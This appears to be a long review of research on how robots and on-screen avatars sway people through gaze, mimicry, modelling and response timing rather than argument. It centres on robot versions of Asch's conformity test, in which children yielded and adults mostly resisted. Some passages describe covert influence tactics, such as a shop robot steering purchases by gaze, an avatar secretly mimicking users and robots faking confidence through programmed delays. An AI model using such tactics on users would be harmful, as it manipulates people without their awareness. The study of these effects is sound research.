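# How robots and AI avatars influence people through behaviour rather than words

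## How behaviour influences people without argument

Robots and computer-animated figures can change what people choose by how they behave, apart from anything they say. For example, a robot beside a shop shelf might turn its head towards one of the packets, without speaking, when a customer approaches. The customer may follow its gaze, notice that packet first and buy it. The robot has given no reason to prefer the packet and made no claim that the customer could check or dispute.

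Psychologists and engineers usually study such effects by taking one known to occur between people and replacing one person with a machine. The machines are embodied AI, meaning AI systems with a body that people see move. Some are physical robots, and others are avatars, which here means software-controlled figures, human-like or animal-like, on a screen or in virtual reality. Their nonverbal cues are the signals other than the content of speech: gaze, posture, gesture, distance, nodding, and how long they take to answer.

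### Three routes of influence

A machine can set an example that people copy, which psychologists call modelling. For example, a person might put money into a collection box after seeing a robot do so.

A machine can also mimic a person. For example, an avatar may tilt its head a few seconds after the person does, without telling them that it is copying them. The designer hopes the person will like the avatar more and be more willing to agree with it, and doesn't expect them to copy it in return.

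Finally, a machine can direct people's attention and actions through its gaze, distance or movement. The shop robot does this by turning its head. A robot that stops in a doorway does it more directly, because people have to wait or walk round it.

One act can influence people in two of these ways at once. The customer may follow the shop robot's gaze as people follow a pointing finger, or may read the gaze as a sign of interest and become interested too, or both. An experimenter who counts only sales cannot tell which happened.

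### Conformity, persuasion and speech

Whether this kind of influence counts as persuasion depends on whether people perceive an attempt to change their minds, according to *Sense and Sensibility* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2025), a study of an educational robot. People conform when they change their position after meeting other people's opinions without perceiving such an attempt. In persuasion they typically do perceive one, which may consist of reasoning, an appeal to emotion or a show of credibility.

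This definition leaves out the purpose of whoever set up the influence. A shop owner may have installed the robot to sell one brand, but customers who see no purpose behind its glance are still conforming. Once a customer works out what the glance is for, it becomes an attempt at persuasion, and the customer can discount it like a sales pitch. The definition also fits changes in opinion better than changes in movement. A robot that blocks half a corridor changes where people walk without necessarily changing what they think.

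Influence without argument can still involve speech. In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) seated people at a table with three small humanoid robots. Each robot answered a simple visual question aloud, without giving reasons, before the person's turn. Anyone who went along with the robots was following their example, just as if the robots had answered by raising their hands.

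When a robot argues, its behaviour accompanies its words, and their effects can be hard to separate. In a study by González-Oliveras and colleagues, a robot discussed eight true-or-false statements about electric circuits with each of 40 Swedish high-school students. On some questions it also showed how certain it was. To seem certain, it spoke 10% faster than its neutral rate, looked directly at the student, widened its eyes and nodded slowly. To seem unsure, it spoke 10% slower, paused, tilted its head and half closed its eyes. The students sided with the robot in 94.4% of cases when it seemed certain, 82.6% when it was neutral and 71.4% when it seemed unsure. But its wording also changed, from "I'm convinced" to "I'm a little unsure", so it is unclear how much of the difference came from its face and voice. The robot was also right on every question where its certainty varied, so the students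 who sided with it when it seemed certain were choosing the correct answer.

Few studies in this field look at pure argument. González-Oliveras and colleagues cite a 2022 review of persuasion by robots in which only one of 54 studies dealt even partly with structured argument. Most of the rest concerned things like assertiveness and emotional cues.

### Why people follow an example

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguished two reasons for going along with others. Normative influence is the pressure to meet other people's expectations, which feels good, and to avoid the ridicule or exclusion that may follow from disappointing them. People under this pressure may say things they do not believe. To measure it, the two psychologists gave 101 students Solomon Asch's line-matching task, in which actors agree on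 an obviously wrong answer. Students who sat face to face with three actors made an average of 7.1 errors in the actors' direction over two series of 18 judgments. The average was 5.9 among students who sat behind partitions, answered by pressing buttons and saw what were supposedly the others' answers as lights on a panel. It rose to 12.5 in a further group who worked behind the same partitions but were told that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. Seven of the fifteen students in this last condition wrote afterwards that they felt an obligation to their group, although yielding to wrong answers hurt its chances of winning.

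Informational influence, by contrast, occurs when people accept what others say or do as evidence about reality. The students behind partitions, who could not see one another, still erred more often than people who judge the lines alone, and Deutsch and Gerard attributed this to informational influence. They conceded that some students had not understood that their answers were anonymous, so a little normative pressure may have remained. Errors also rose when the experimenters took the lines away before anyone answered, since people who are unsure rely more on others' opinions. The two kinds of influence tend to have different effects. According to OpenTextBC's textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming*, informational influence normally leads to private acceptance, a real change of mind. Deutsch and Gerard wrote that a person may well give way to a trusted measuring instrument that contradicts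 their eyes, but that this could hardly count as normative influence "except in the most indirect sense". On that view, a robot can influence people by giving them information but cannot make them feel group pressure.

People also learn by watching others, even when they have no question to answer and no group to please. Bandura (1971), in *Social Learning Theory*, held that people acquire most of their behaviour through example, deliberately or inadvertently, because trial and error is slow and sometimes fatal. Observers learn about consequences as well as techniques. Someone who sees others do a frightening thing unharmed may lose the fear of it, and someone who sees others punished may hold back. Learning about consequences matters more for robots, since people already know how to do things like drop a coin into a box. EBSCO's reference entry *Social Learning Theory* lists four components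 of learning by observation: attention to the model, retention of what it did, the physical ability to reproduce it, and a motive for doing so. A robot should attract attention easily because it is an unusual sight. It is less certain to provide a motive, because Bandura's examples concern human models, whose rewards and injuries are a fair guide to the observer's own. A robot that takes a risk and comes to no harm shows a person rather little about whether the risk is safe.

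### Computers as social actors

In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) concluded from thirty-five studies that people respond to computers, television and other media as they respond to real people and places. Researchers call the part of this theory about computers the "computers are social actors" hypothesis, or CASA. In the experiment that Reeves and Nass present as their prototype, people judged a computer more favourably when that computer asked for the judgement than when a different one did, much as people are kinder about a book when its author asks their opinion. According to Reeves and Nass, movement alone could have such effects. They describe a candidate in a televised presidential debate who left the podium and walked towards a questioner, and say that many viewers at home liked his reply because he seemed to come closer to them. This example is an anecdote, but they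 also report measurements in which motion on a screen, especially towards the viewer, stimulated the brain as real motion does.

Reeves and Nass give an evolutionary explanation. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, and anything that seemed to approach was approaching. People therefore automatically accept what seems real as real, and disbelief takes effort that they cannot keep up when they are tired or busy. Reeves and Nass distinguish this from anthropomorphism, the mistaken belief that an object is human. Their participants knew that computers have no feelings.

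Applied to robots, the hypothesis implies that a person can yield to a robot without thinking it has opinions, and that expertise gives no protection. It also implies that asking people whether the robot swayed them is of little use, because they cannot observe the response in themselves. Vollmer and colleagues also concluded that people of every age should submit involuntarily to social pressure from robots, and tested this. Children went along with the robots' wrong answers but adults did not, which the researchers took as a reason to refine CASA rather than drop it.

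Heyselaar (2023) challenged the theory more directly in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeating the politeness experiment from its original script. A computer presented 20 facts about American culture, set a test, and then praised its own teaching. Participants rated the computer either on the same machine or on an identical one next door. In the 1994 original, with ten people in each group, the ratings averaged 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other. When Heyselaar tested 132 people in 2022, the average was 5.7 on both.

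Heyselaar attributes the change to novelty. In the early 1990s a computer that did anything social was new to its users, and the effect wore off as the machines became ordinary. The same may happen with chatbots and robots. Heyselaar adds that people now tend to assume that computers share data, so the participants may have been polite to both machines. It is also possible that the original difference, between groups of ten, was partly luck. Whichever explanation is right, the claim that everyone responds this way to every medium, whatever their experience, has lost some of its best-known evidence. The experiment is weaker evidence about robots, because its script excluded pictures and voices and the machine called itself "this computer", never "I". A robot with a face and a moving head gives people far more to respond to socially.

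The broadest evidence on that point comes from Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), who pooled 146 studies comparing an artificial partner with a human one that performed equally well in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*. They report differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large, and a minus sign means a weaker response to the machine.

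| Response | Difference | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Social alignment (taking advice, moving in time, adjusting distance) | −0.00 | 22 |
| Behavioural trust (relying on the partner under uncertainty) | −0.02 | 18 |
| Moral engagement | −0.38 | 8 |
| Prosocial behaviour (sharing, helping) | −0.65 | 9 |
| Seeing the partner as capable of intentional action | −0.71 | 11 |

People adjust to a machine about as much as they adjust to a person, although they share less with it and credit it with less of a mind. The similar adjustment matches the half of Reeves and Nass's claim that matters for influence. However, every study in the pool paired one person with one partner, so the result does not show whether a group of robots exerts the same pressure as a group of people.

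Researchers writing in 2026 have mostly kept the media equation but narrowed it. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) treats its core assumption as valid, with a possible exception for desktop computers. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) reports that people's immediate sense of agency when they tell a computer to do something fits the theory, but that habits from dealing with people carry over only in part. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) leaves open which features make a computer a social actor again. In text chatbots, at least, no feature seems to have much effect. A meta-analysis with 41,642 participants, *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses* (2025), puts the average effect of human-like cues at 0.36 standard deviations. Chatbots have no gaze or posture, so the figure may not apply to machines that do.

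### Robots with hidden operators

For many of the robots in this research, a person in another room chose what the robot said and when it moved, without the participants' knowledge. Researchers often call this form of teleoperation the Wizard of Oz method. It lets them study a robot's behaviour before anyone has built a machine that can produce it unaided. Other experiments needed only behaviour that existing robots could produce. The robots used by Vollmer and colleagues gave fixed answers that software triggered over a wireless network, and the robot used by González-Oliveras and colleagues was fully autonomous.

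A study with a hidden operator is good evidence of how people react to a robot's behaviour, but not that a robot can behave that way by itself. The operator may also see the participant and use human judgement to time a nod or a glance, which would account for some of the measured influence. Zhou and colleagues found little sign of this effect in people's ratings of qualities such as rapport and empathy. Compared with human partners, machines with hidden operators scored 0.12 standard deviations higher (eight studies) and autonomous ones 0.02 higher (four studies), and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Participants who only read about an encounter rated the machine 0.71 standard deviations below the human (five studies). These comparisons are of ratings and don't measure people's choices.

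People's beliefs about who controls a robot or avatar may matter more than who actually controls it. Zhou and colleagues describe the Threshold Model of Social Influence, a theory that people's deliberate social responses grow stronger when they think a human controls an on-screen figure, while their quick, automatic reactions stay the same. If the theory is right, a participant who suspects that a human is operating a robot could conform more to its answers without following its gaze any more than before. To interpret a robot study, readers therefore need to know both who controlled the robot and who the participants thought controlled it.

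## Robots that give wrong answers in Asch's line test

Several research teams have repeated Solomon Asch's line-matching experiment with robots in place of the actors to find out whether a group of robots can put pressure on a person. Anyone can see the right answer in this task, so people who repeat a wrong answer they heard from others probably did not need the information. Researchers therefore usually attribute these errors to normative influence.

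### Asch's procedure and his two conformity rates

In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), Asch describes showing two cards to groups of seven to nine male college students in a classroom. One card had a single line. The other had three lines, one the same length as the first and the others longer or shorter by roughly 2 to 4.5 centimetres. The students called out, in seating order, which of the three matched the single line. All but one were confederates, who posed as participants but followed a script. The real participant sat next to last, so he heard all but one of the others answer first.

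Each session had 18 trials. On six neutral trials, including the first two, the confederates answered correctly, which helped them seem trustworthy. On the 12 critical trials, they all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 real participants answered wrongly on 36.8% of the critical trials, whereas people judging the lines alone were wrong less than 1% of the time. About a quarter of the participants never went along with the group, and a few did so nearly every time. Participants made three errors in 738 judgements on the neutral trials, according to Asch's longer report, *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956).

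Later papers give Asch's conformity rate as either 32% or 37%, and both figures come from Asch. The 32% is from his first report, in 1951. Vollmer and colleagues use it, as does *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 review that criticises textbooks for dwelling on the 32% of answers that conformed and neglecting the 68% that did not. The 37% is rounded from 36.8%, the rate among the 123 students, who came from three colleges with rates of 33.4%, 43.0% and 39.3%. The 1955 article also gives a similar figure to the 32%, 31.8%, but this is the error rate from a separate series in which each participant faced exactly three opponents.

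That series is the most useful for judging the robot studies. A single opponent produced errors on 3.6% of trials, two produced 13.6% and three produced 31.8%, but larger groups added little, and fifteen opponents produced no more errors than three. A group of three or four robots should therefore be big enough, if robots influence people the way other people do. The rates may be high by later standards, since the 2023 paper *The power of social influence* cites an average of 25% across 44 close replications.

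Asch's interviews also revealed motives other than fear of standing out. Some of those who yielded had quickly decided that they were wrong and the group was right. Others went along so as not to spoil the experimenter's results.

### Early robot versions with adults

Brandstetter, Racz and colleagues ran the first of these robot versions at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand (*A peer pressure experiment*, 2014). Their confederates were either four people or four Naos, toy-like humanoid robots about 58 centimetres tall. The researchers dressed each Nao differently and gave it a recorded human voice. Adults followed the human group but not the robots, whether the lines were easy or hard to tell apart.

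Much of the same team then published a fuller experiment with a similar set-up, *Participants conform to humans but not to humanoid robots* (Beckner, Racz and colleagues, 2016). Of its 78 students, 23 sat with four human actors, 19 sat with four Naos and the rest worked alone. The robots spoke with the actors' recorded voices, so the two groups sounded alike. The students did the line task and a grammar task, in which everyone in turn put a different verb into the past tense. The actors and robots added "-ed" to verbs that never take it, saying "runned" for "ran". Students working alone made this mistake on 6% of such verbs, compared with 27% for those who sat with people and 11% for those who sat with robots. On the easy lines, students working alone made errors 2% of the time, and those who sat with robots did so 1% of the time.

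The students with robots did not differ significantly from those working alone, but with a group of only 19 people, the estimate is imprecise. On the items with one clear answer, the margin of error runs from robots cutting the odds of a conforming answer to about a third to robots raising them ninefold. Human confederates raised the odds by an estimated factor of nearly fifty. The robots therefore had much less influence than people, though they may have had a little. Beckner and colleagues suggest that the students did not think the robots had minds that could judge them. They add that people might come to see robots as peers if the robots chatted with them beforehand or behaved less predictably.

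Shiomi and Hagita tested a larger group of robots in *Do Synchronized Multiple Robots Exert Peer Pressure?* (2016). Twenty adults judged lines that differed by only one to three millimetres. Six robots, each 28 centimetres tall, also gave answers, and a seventh acted as host. In one session the robots answered one after another, as Asch's students had. In another they answered in unison and then looked at the participant. In a third the participant answered alone. People reported more pressure when the robots spoke in unison, although the average rating stayed below the middle of the scale. They also tended to make more errors in the unison session than when alone, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

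These extra errors did not clearly follow the robots' answers, so the chorus may simply have distracted people. Several participants called the robots cute. The test for conformity was also weak, because Shiomi and Hagita compared only the two sessions in which robots gave answers, so they would have missed any conformity that was equal in both.

### Adults and children with three robots

Vollmer and colleagues added children to the comparison. They first randomly assigned 60 adults aged 18 to 69 to take the test alone, with three human confederates, or with three Naos, with 20 people in each condition. They then tested 43 children aged seven to nine in an empty classroom at a primary school near Plymouth, 21 of them alone and 22 with the robots. Everyone completed 18 trials with Asch's line lengths, shown on a television screen instead of cards. The screen was too narrow for Asch's spacing,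 so the lines were closer together and easier to compare.

The researchers presented the robots as individuals. They named them Snap, Crackle and Pop and gave each one its own eye colour and pitch of voice. The robots blinked and moved their heads, wrists and fingers slightly. While explaining the task, the experimenter made eye contact with each robot as well as with the participant.

When a new set of lines appeared, the robots turned towards the screen at slightly different speeds. Each paused for 0.75 to 1.5 seconds before answering, and sometimes then looked at the participant for 1.5 seconds before turning back to the screen. The researchers added these glances to apply some social pressure, whereas Asch had told his confederates not to look directly at the participant. The researchers did not test a group without the glances, so it is unclear whether the glances made any difference.

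The adults with human confederates were less accurate on critical trials than the adults who worked alone, and 83% of their errors repeated the confederates' answer. The adults with robots were as accurate as those who worked alone. The three groups did not differ on neutral trials.

Even the human confederates had a modest effect by Asch's standards. The 20 adults tested with them made 35 errors in 240 critical judgements, or 15%, as calculated from the percentages and test statistics that Vollmer and colleagues report. That is less than half the rate Asch found with three opponents. It fits a review of 133 studies, cited by the researchers, which found that conformity among adults has declined since the 1950s. Most adults resisted the people too, so saying that adults conform to people but resist robots overstates the difference. However, the margin of error around the robot result excludes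 an effect as large as the human one.

The children did worse with the robots present, averaging 75%, or 65 errors in 264 critical judgements. The careers website The Ladders gives their average score without robots as 87%. Of the errors made with the robots present, 48 (74%) repeated the robots' answer. Some of the 48 would probably have occurred anyway, since children working alone also made mistakes. The robots caused roughly one extra wrong answer in every eight critical trials.

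### Other explanations for the children's errors

Two results suggest that the children's worse performance was not simply due to the excitement of having three talking robots in the classroom. First, children who were not concentrating should also have made more errors on neutral trials, when the robots were just as distracting but answered correctly. Their accuracy on those trials was slightly higher than that of the children working alone, though the difference was not statistically significant. Second, each trial offered two wrong answers, so careless errors should have matched the robots' answer about half the time, but 74% did.

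Distraction might have added to the errors, but it cannot explain the pattern by itself. Children who copied the robots' correct answers on the neutral trials could have scored well there despite losing concentration, but that explanation assumes the copying that is in dispute.

It is less certain why the children copied the robots. Vollmer and colleagues call it normative conformity, because the answers were plain to see. But the children got about 13% wrong when alone, compared with less than 1% for Asch's students, so the answers were less plain to them. A child unsure of a line might have taken three matching answers as evidence, which would be informational conformity. Letting children answer privately is one way to tell the two apart. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* describes an experiment in which four-year-olds followed other children more when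 answering aloud in public than when pointing in private. In another experiment, children gave the same wrong answer as a group of adults, but relied on what they saw when they had to choose the longest line to build a bridge for a toy rabbit. The Plymouth children only answered aloud in front of the robots, so nobody knows what they would have chosen in private.

Vollmer and colleagues also did not test children with human confederates, because all but one of the children in each session would have had to act convincingly. They acknowledge this limitation, which means the experiment cannot show whether robots sway children as strongly as other children do. *Social conformity persists* reports that in an earlier version of Asch's test by Walker and Andrade, in which three classmates gave the wrong answers, 85% of the three- to five-year-olds and 42% of the six- to eight-year-olds conformed.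 Those figures are percentages of children, while the Plymouth figures are percentages of answers, so the two sets cannot be compared directly. Still, Walker and Andrade's results make it likely that children of the age tested in Plymouth would also have yielded to human peers, and that the Plymouth result partly reflects how easily children yield to anyone.

The two robot groups differed in more than age. The adults came to a university laboratory and read an information sheet saying that the research was about visual discrimination in humans and robots. This may have led them to expect the robots to see badly, which would give them little reason to feel foolish for disagreeing. The experimenter told the children that they were taking an "eye test". Part of the gap between adults and children could come from what each group thought the robots were there for.

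The experimenter may also have influenced the children, because he was an adult in a school who treated the robots as fellow participants and wrote down their wrong answers without comment. A child could easily have concluded that he agreed with them. Asch had the same worry about his adult participants, and called the experimenter "a third force" whose reactions they watched for clues. Vollmer and colleagues accept that the robots may have got their authority from the experimenter, but say this would still be peer pressure from robots, since robots usually belong to a person or organisation and may pass on that owner's influence. This reply is reasonable for predicting what a school's robot could do in a lesson, but less convincing as an explanation of why the children yielded, because obeying an adult through a robot is different from wanting to fit in with robots. Having the experimenter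 openly doubt the robots, or leave the room, would have helped to separate these two explanations.

The small groups are less of a problem for the children's result than for the adults'. The researchers calculated that the children's experiment had a little over a 71% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which is usually considered large. An experiment this small can easily miss a real effect, but this one found an effect, and chance alone would produce a drop as large as the one on critical trials in only about two of every thousand experiments. The size of the drop is less certain. All 43 children came from two year groups at one school and took part on a single day.

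If the age difference is real, the robots' size may help explain it. Bielefeld University's *Children Put on by Robots* (2018) reports Vollmer's suggestion that children are more likely to see a 60-centimetre robot as being on their own level. The team had raised the robots on boxes for the adults, so that their faces were about as far below the participant's as in the children's sessions, but this didn't change the size of the Nao robots. In the University of Plymouth's *Robots have power to significantly influence children's opinions*, Tony Belpaeme, one of the researchers, says that children may feel more affinity with robots. Neither explanation has much evidence yet. The size explanation predicts that adults would yield to adult-sized robots, which could be tested.

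### Older children and teenagers

*Children conform, adults resist* has no data on people between the ages of 9 and 18, and it called for studies to fill the gap. A 2026 paper, *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, reports that in research since then, children under ten still tend to conform to robots, while adults have resisted in many studies. Research with older children has mostly used other tasks, and it suggests that conformity depends on the situation as well as age.

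In *Who will you imitate?* (Pusceddu, Cocchella and colleagues, 2025), a Nao robot led an imitation game with 18 groups of four children and teenagers. When the robot made odd gestures, the players tended to copy one of the other young people instead, even though the robot was the leader. Each Plymouth child, by contrast, faced the robots with no other child in the room. That difference may matter more than the change of task from judging lines to copying gestures, or the older age of some players. Asch had found that a single truthful partner cut participants' errors to a quarter, and a classmate who ignores the robot may have a similar effect. If so, the Plymouth result applies less well to a classroom with one robot and many children than to a child alone with several robots that agree.

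Teenagers do follow a robot's wrong answers when it gives reasons for them. The robot that discussed electric circuits with Swedish high-school students, whose average age was nearly 18, argued for the wrong answer on two easy questions out of eight. González-Oliveras and colleagues estimated from an earlier test how well each student should have done, and found that the robot had shifted 75% of them away from that level, upwards where it was right and downwards where it was wrong. Students with more experience of AI language models were more likely to follow it, especially on the two questions where it was wrong. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* describes another experiment, in which a large majority of students accepted a robot's incorrect solution to a maths problem, though those who took pride in being good at maths resisted more. In both experiments the students had arguments to weigh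 and problems they could not solve at a glance, so the results do not show that teenagers would give a wrong answer about the length of a line because three robots had given it.

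## Robots that adults follow when the answer is uncertain

Adults follow robots more often when they cannot check the answer themselves. In the robot versions of Asch's test, they could see which line was the right length, and most ignored robots that named a different one. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a paper on advice from several AI systems at once, reports that in earlier research people conformed less to robots and avatars than to other people in simple visual tasks. Informational conformity to robots, which means treating their answers as evidence of what is correct, was stronger in very uncertain tasks, such as judging someone's emotions.

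### A picture game with no obvious answer

In *Humans Conform to Robots*, Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018) suggested that Asch's line task had given participants in earlier experiments little reason to follow robots that were obviously wrong, because the participants were sure of their own answers and unsure how far to trust the robots. The researchers therefore replaced the line task with an adapted version of the card game Dixit. In each round, players saw a word, such as "irony", and six cards with whimsical drawings, and chose the card that best fitted the word.

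Thirty adults (average age 27) each played 20 rounds with three MyKeepon robots. These are snowman-shaped toys, 15 centimetres tall, that can turn, lean and bob. Each robot had its own name, clothes, voice and tablet computer. A fourth robot, which appeared only on video, announced the word and later the correct card. The experimenter left the room after a practice round, so the adults, unlike the Plymouth children, could not look to the experimenter for approval.

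Everyone first chose a card privately. The 15 people in the experimental group then saw a shared screen with a cross on a card for each player who had chosen it, without names. The 15 people in the control group saw the cards without crosses. All players could then change their choice before the fourth robot gave the answer and the screen showed each player's final choice.

In six critical rounds, the three robots all chose the same card, which was always a reasonable answer but never the one the person had picked. A person in the experimental group therefore saw three crosses on one card and their own cross on another. The researchers kept the robots silent in these rounds to rule out verbal persuasion. In the other rounds, the robots sometimes agreed with the person, disagreed with one another or changed their own choices. This made the game seem genuine and showed people that they could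 change their minds.

People in the experimental group switched to the robots' card in 26 of 90 critical rounds (28.9%). The control group, who could not see the robots' choice, switched to the same card in 5 of 90 (5.6%). Two-thirds of the experimental group switched at least once, compared with a fifth of the control group.

Salomons and colleagues describe their rate as similar to the 37% that Asch observed. However, Asch's students gave up an answer that they could see was right, whereas these players were only guessing. The robots' card was also correct in three of the six critical rounds, so switching to it was no worse than keeping their own guess.

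### Information or pressure

One of the critical rounds suggests that people were using the robots as a source of information. The word was "control", and every participant picked a card showing a hand holding a tornado. The robots then chose another card, and nobody switched. If being the only one to disagree had been enough to make people switch, some should have switched in this round too. All 26 switches in the experimental group came from the other five critical rounds, where participants switched 35% of the time.

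Participants' own explanations are consistent with this. When the researchers asked participants whether they had ever changed an answer because of the robots, and why, 69% of the experimental group said that the robots were cleverer or that a group was more likely to be right than one person. "I assumed I wouldn't be the lone right one," one of them wrote. Nobody gave pressure as the reason. Yet on a five-point scale, the experimental group reported more pressure from the robots than the control group did (2.7 against 1.6), and those who reported more pressure switched more often. These ratings are hard to interpret, because people who had switched may have concluded afterwards that they must have been under pressure.

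People also became less willing to follow the robots after doing so had led to a wrong answer. Those who had switched to the robots' answer switched again in the next critical round 55% of the time if they had been right, compared with 29% if they had been wrong. More than half of the people who switched and got it wrong never followed the robots again. Informational conformity predicts this, because a source that has just been wrong is worse evidence. Someone who only wanted to fit in would have had just as much reason to switch after a mistake.

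People who had kept their own card switched next time in about a quarter of cases, whether or not they had been right. A bad experience therefore lowered the switching rate of people who had followed the robots to roughly that of everyone else, not below it. These percentages are based on only 26 switches. Everyone also got the words in the same order, including the easy word "control", so part of the drop may be due to which word came next.

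Much of the same team, including Salomons and Strohkorb Sebo, ran a larger experiment for *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots*. They had 63 people play the same kind of game and varied what each person knew about the robots' choices. People who had more information about the robots' answers switched more, which again suggests informational conformity. But people who knew they were in a minority also switched more than those who didn't. They also reported more pressure, and those who switched more often reported more of it. The team concluded that robots can cause both informational and normative conformity. The evidence for normative conformity is weaker, because learning that three other players disagree also gives people a reason to think their answer is wrong.

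According to *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, research that separated normative from informational influence found that people had more normative influence than machines, but that people, robots and ordinary computers had similar informational influence. If so, a robot may not need much of a body to influence someone who is unsure. *Social Conformity to Bots* (2026) supports this with a 2022 experiment in which 72 students at Heidelberg University took a quiz, then took it again while seeing the unanimous answers of three bots. The instructions identified them as bots, and each was represented only by a computer-generated portrait and a nickname. On general-knowledge questions, the students made 63.4% of the possible switches towards the bots' answers, net of switches away from them. On statements about economic policy, they moved 22.9% of the distance towards the bots' opinion.

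The students who had known fewer of the facts conformed more, as one would expect if they were looking for information. They also earned money for correct answers. But the same students moved further towards the bots' opinions on economic policy, where no answer was correct. Either they thought the bots knew more about economics too, or some people are more willing to go along with others.

### Two robots that disagree with one person

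Adults sometimes follow robots even when nobody tells them who was right. In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025) tested 17 students and researchers at Ghent University. Each participant sat at a desk between two Furhat robots, which are human-like heads with projected faces. In each of 21 trials, the participant looked at a set of images and chose which of two words described it better. The robots then said in turn which word they would choose, and the participant confirmed or changed the answer. The team had used an online survey to select image sets that both words described about equally well.

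Participants switched to the robots' word in 15 of 66 trials (22.7%) when both robots disagreed with them. They switched in 4 of 204 trials (about 2%) when only one robot disagreed, and in none of the 87 trials when both agreed.

One robot siding with the participant was therefore enough to remove nearly all of the other's influence. Asch likewise found that a single human opponent had hardly any effect on his students, and that a single ally made it much easier for them to resist a majority. The robot experiment cannot separate these two effects because it had only two robots and two words, so any robot that did not oppose the participant was an ally.

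Pusceddu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people would prefer to follow a robot that seemed to understand human values. Between rounds of the word task, both robots described pictures. One related them to human life, saying of a parent and child, for example, that it is wonderful to have someone to take care of you. The other commented only on how the pictures looked, saying for example that it liked the pastel colours. Most participants (82.4%) could tell afterwards which robot was which. They rated the first robot as more loyal and looked at it more than at the other while it was describing a picture, but they followed it no more often. However, participants switched only four times in all the trials where the robots disagreed with each other, so the experiment could hardly have detected a difference.

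Participants also took longer to settle on a final answer when both robots disagreed with them than when only one did. The researchers think the robots made participants doubt their first choice, and suggest that a robot could make people pause in the same way over a possible scam message. The evidence is preliminary, since the researchers recruited participants in person from their own building and did not compare the robots with human confederates.

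### One robot in a group of people

Adults may resist a group made up entirely of robots and still yield to a human group that includes one. In *Adults still can't resist*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2022) argued that people are more likely to meet robots in mostly human groups than to face several robots alone. They placed a single robot in the group for Asch's task and reported that it induced normative conformity. Uncertainty does not explain this result well, because the right answer in Asch's task is easy to see.

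The finding is compatible with what Vollmer and colleagues found in Plymouth. Their three robots had to create all the pressure themselves, while Qin's robot joined people who could already exert it, which makes it harder to tell how much of the pressure came from the robot. Asch found that going beyond three opponents made little difference, so adding a robot or a person to a group that already agrees might add very little pressure.

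The robot's own influence was clearer when it disagreed with the majority. When it gave the correct answer, participants conformed less to the majority and judged the lines more accurately. A human dissenter had a similar but somewhat stronger effect. When the robot gave a different wrong answer, participants conformed less to the majority but were no more accurate. Asch's task offers only three lines, so a wrong answer that differed from the majority's had to match the robot's. Some participants therefore apparently repeated the robot's mistake instead of the majority's.

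The finding that adults resist robots therefore applies to groups of robots on questions with a clear answer. Adults give way more easily when the answer is uncertain and the robots agree with one another, or when other people are already pressing them towards the same answer. The second situation may be common, for example if a company places one robot in a team of employees. The robot could also help people resist the rest of the team by disagreeing with it.

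The type of question matters in mixed groups too. *Mixing It Up*, a 2019 experiment, placed people in groups with different proportions of humans and machines and gave them a social task and an analytical one. People went along with their group more often on the analytical task, where they may expect computers to do better. However, this result is an average across all the groups, so it may reflect the tasks as much as trust in machines.

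*Investigating Conformity and the Role of Personality in a Visual Decision Task* (2022) does report that adults conformed to humanoid robots, with no other people in the group, when judging images in a version of Asch's test. Participants' scores for openness, a personality trait, helped predict their conformity. But the experiment had no comparison group that did the task alone, so it is unclear how many of the answers that matched the robots' were ordinary mistakes.

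### How quickly the others answer

Group members can influence people by how quickly they answer as well as by what they answer. In *Hard to Resist Quicker Decisions* (April 2026), Lei, Pan and colleagues note that earlier researchers on conformity looked almost exclusively at what group members chose. Lei and Pan's team ran three studies on the effect of response time in groups that mixed people and robots. Participants conformed more when the others decided quickly and less when the others decided slowly. Quick answers influenced participants more when they came from people than when they came from robots.

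Lei and colleagues attribute the difference between people and robots to perceived confidence. A person who answers at once seems to have no doubts, and an unsure participant may take this as a sign that the answer is right, without learning anything more about the question. Speed does less to make a robot seem confident, probably because people expect machines to be fast whether or not their answers are right.

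Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, found evidence of such expectations in seven studies with 1,928 participants. In the first two studies, participants imagined working as university admissions officers or sales officers. They received predictions from either a colleague or an algorithm and were told that each had come, for example, "immediately" or "after a long pause". They judged the colleague's slow predictions to be more accurate than the quick ones, but the algorithm's slow predictions to be less accurate. The effects were small, at 0.15 to 0.25 standard deviations for the colleague and 0.11 to 0.14 for the algorithm. In a later study, where participants earned money for good sports predictions, they relied more on an algorithm when it was quick.

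Participants thought that slow predictions had taken more effort, whether they came from a colleague or from the StatCast algorithm. They counted this effort in favour of a colleague's prediction because they considered forecasting hard for people, but not in favour of StatCast's because they considered it easy for algorithms.

In both sets of studies, machines lost influence by being slow, but the results for people differed. Lei and colleagues found that participants were more inclined to follow quick people, while Efendić and colleagues found that participants trusted slow people more. This may be because a pause means different things in the two tasks. Efendić and colleagues explain that observers tend to read a pause as doubt when someone is deciding by preference, but as care when the task seems to need hard work. Predicting how a student will do at university seems to need hard work,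 whereas a group member who hesitates over a simpler judgement may just look unsure.

When each participant saw only fast or only slow predictions, those who saw slow ones judged the algorithm more harshly the longer they used it. Someone meeting a robot for the first time may not notice that it is responding more slowly than usual.

The robot that discussed electric circuits with Swedish students seemed unsure partly by pausing. The work on response time suggests that the pauses alone could have had some effect. A person's hesitation usually partly reflects how difficult the decision is, but a programmer can give a robot any delay, however long the computation takes. A robot's quick answer may therefore suggest unfounded confidence.

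### An AI agent that gives way on cue

Most of the robots in these experiments gave their answers without reasons, but a robot can have much more influence when it explains its answer. In the maths experiment in *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, 3 of 22 secondary-school students sided with the robot as soon as it disagreed with them, and another 11 did so after it argued for its incorrect solution.

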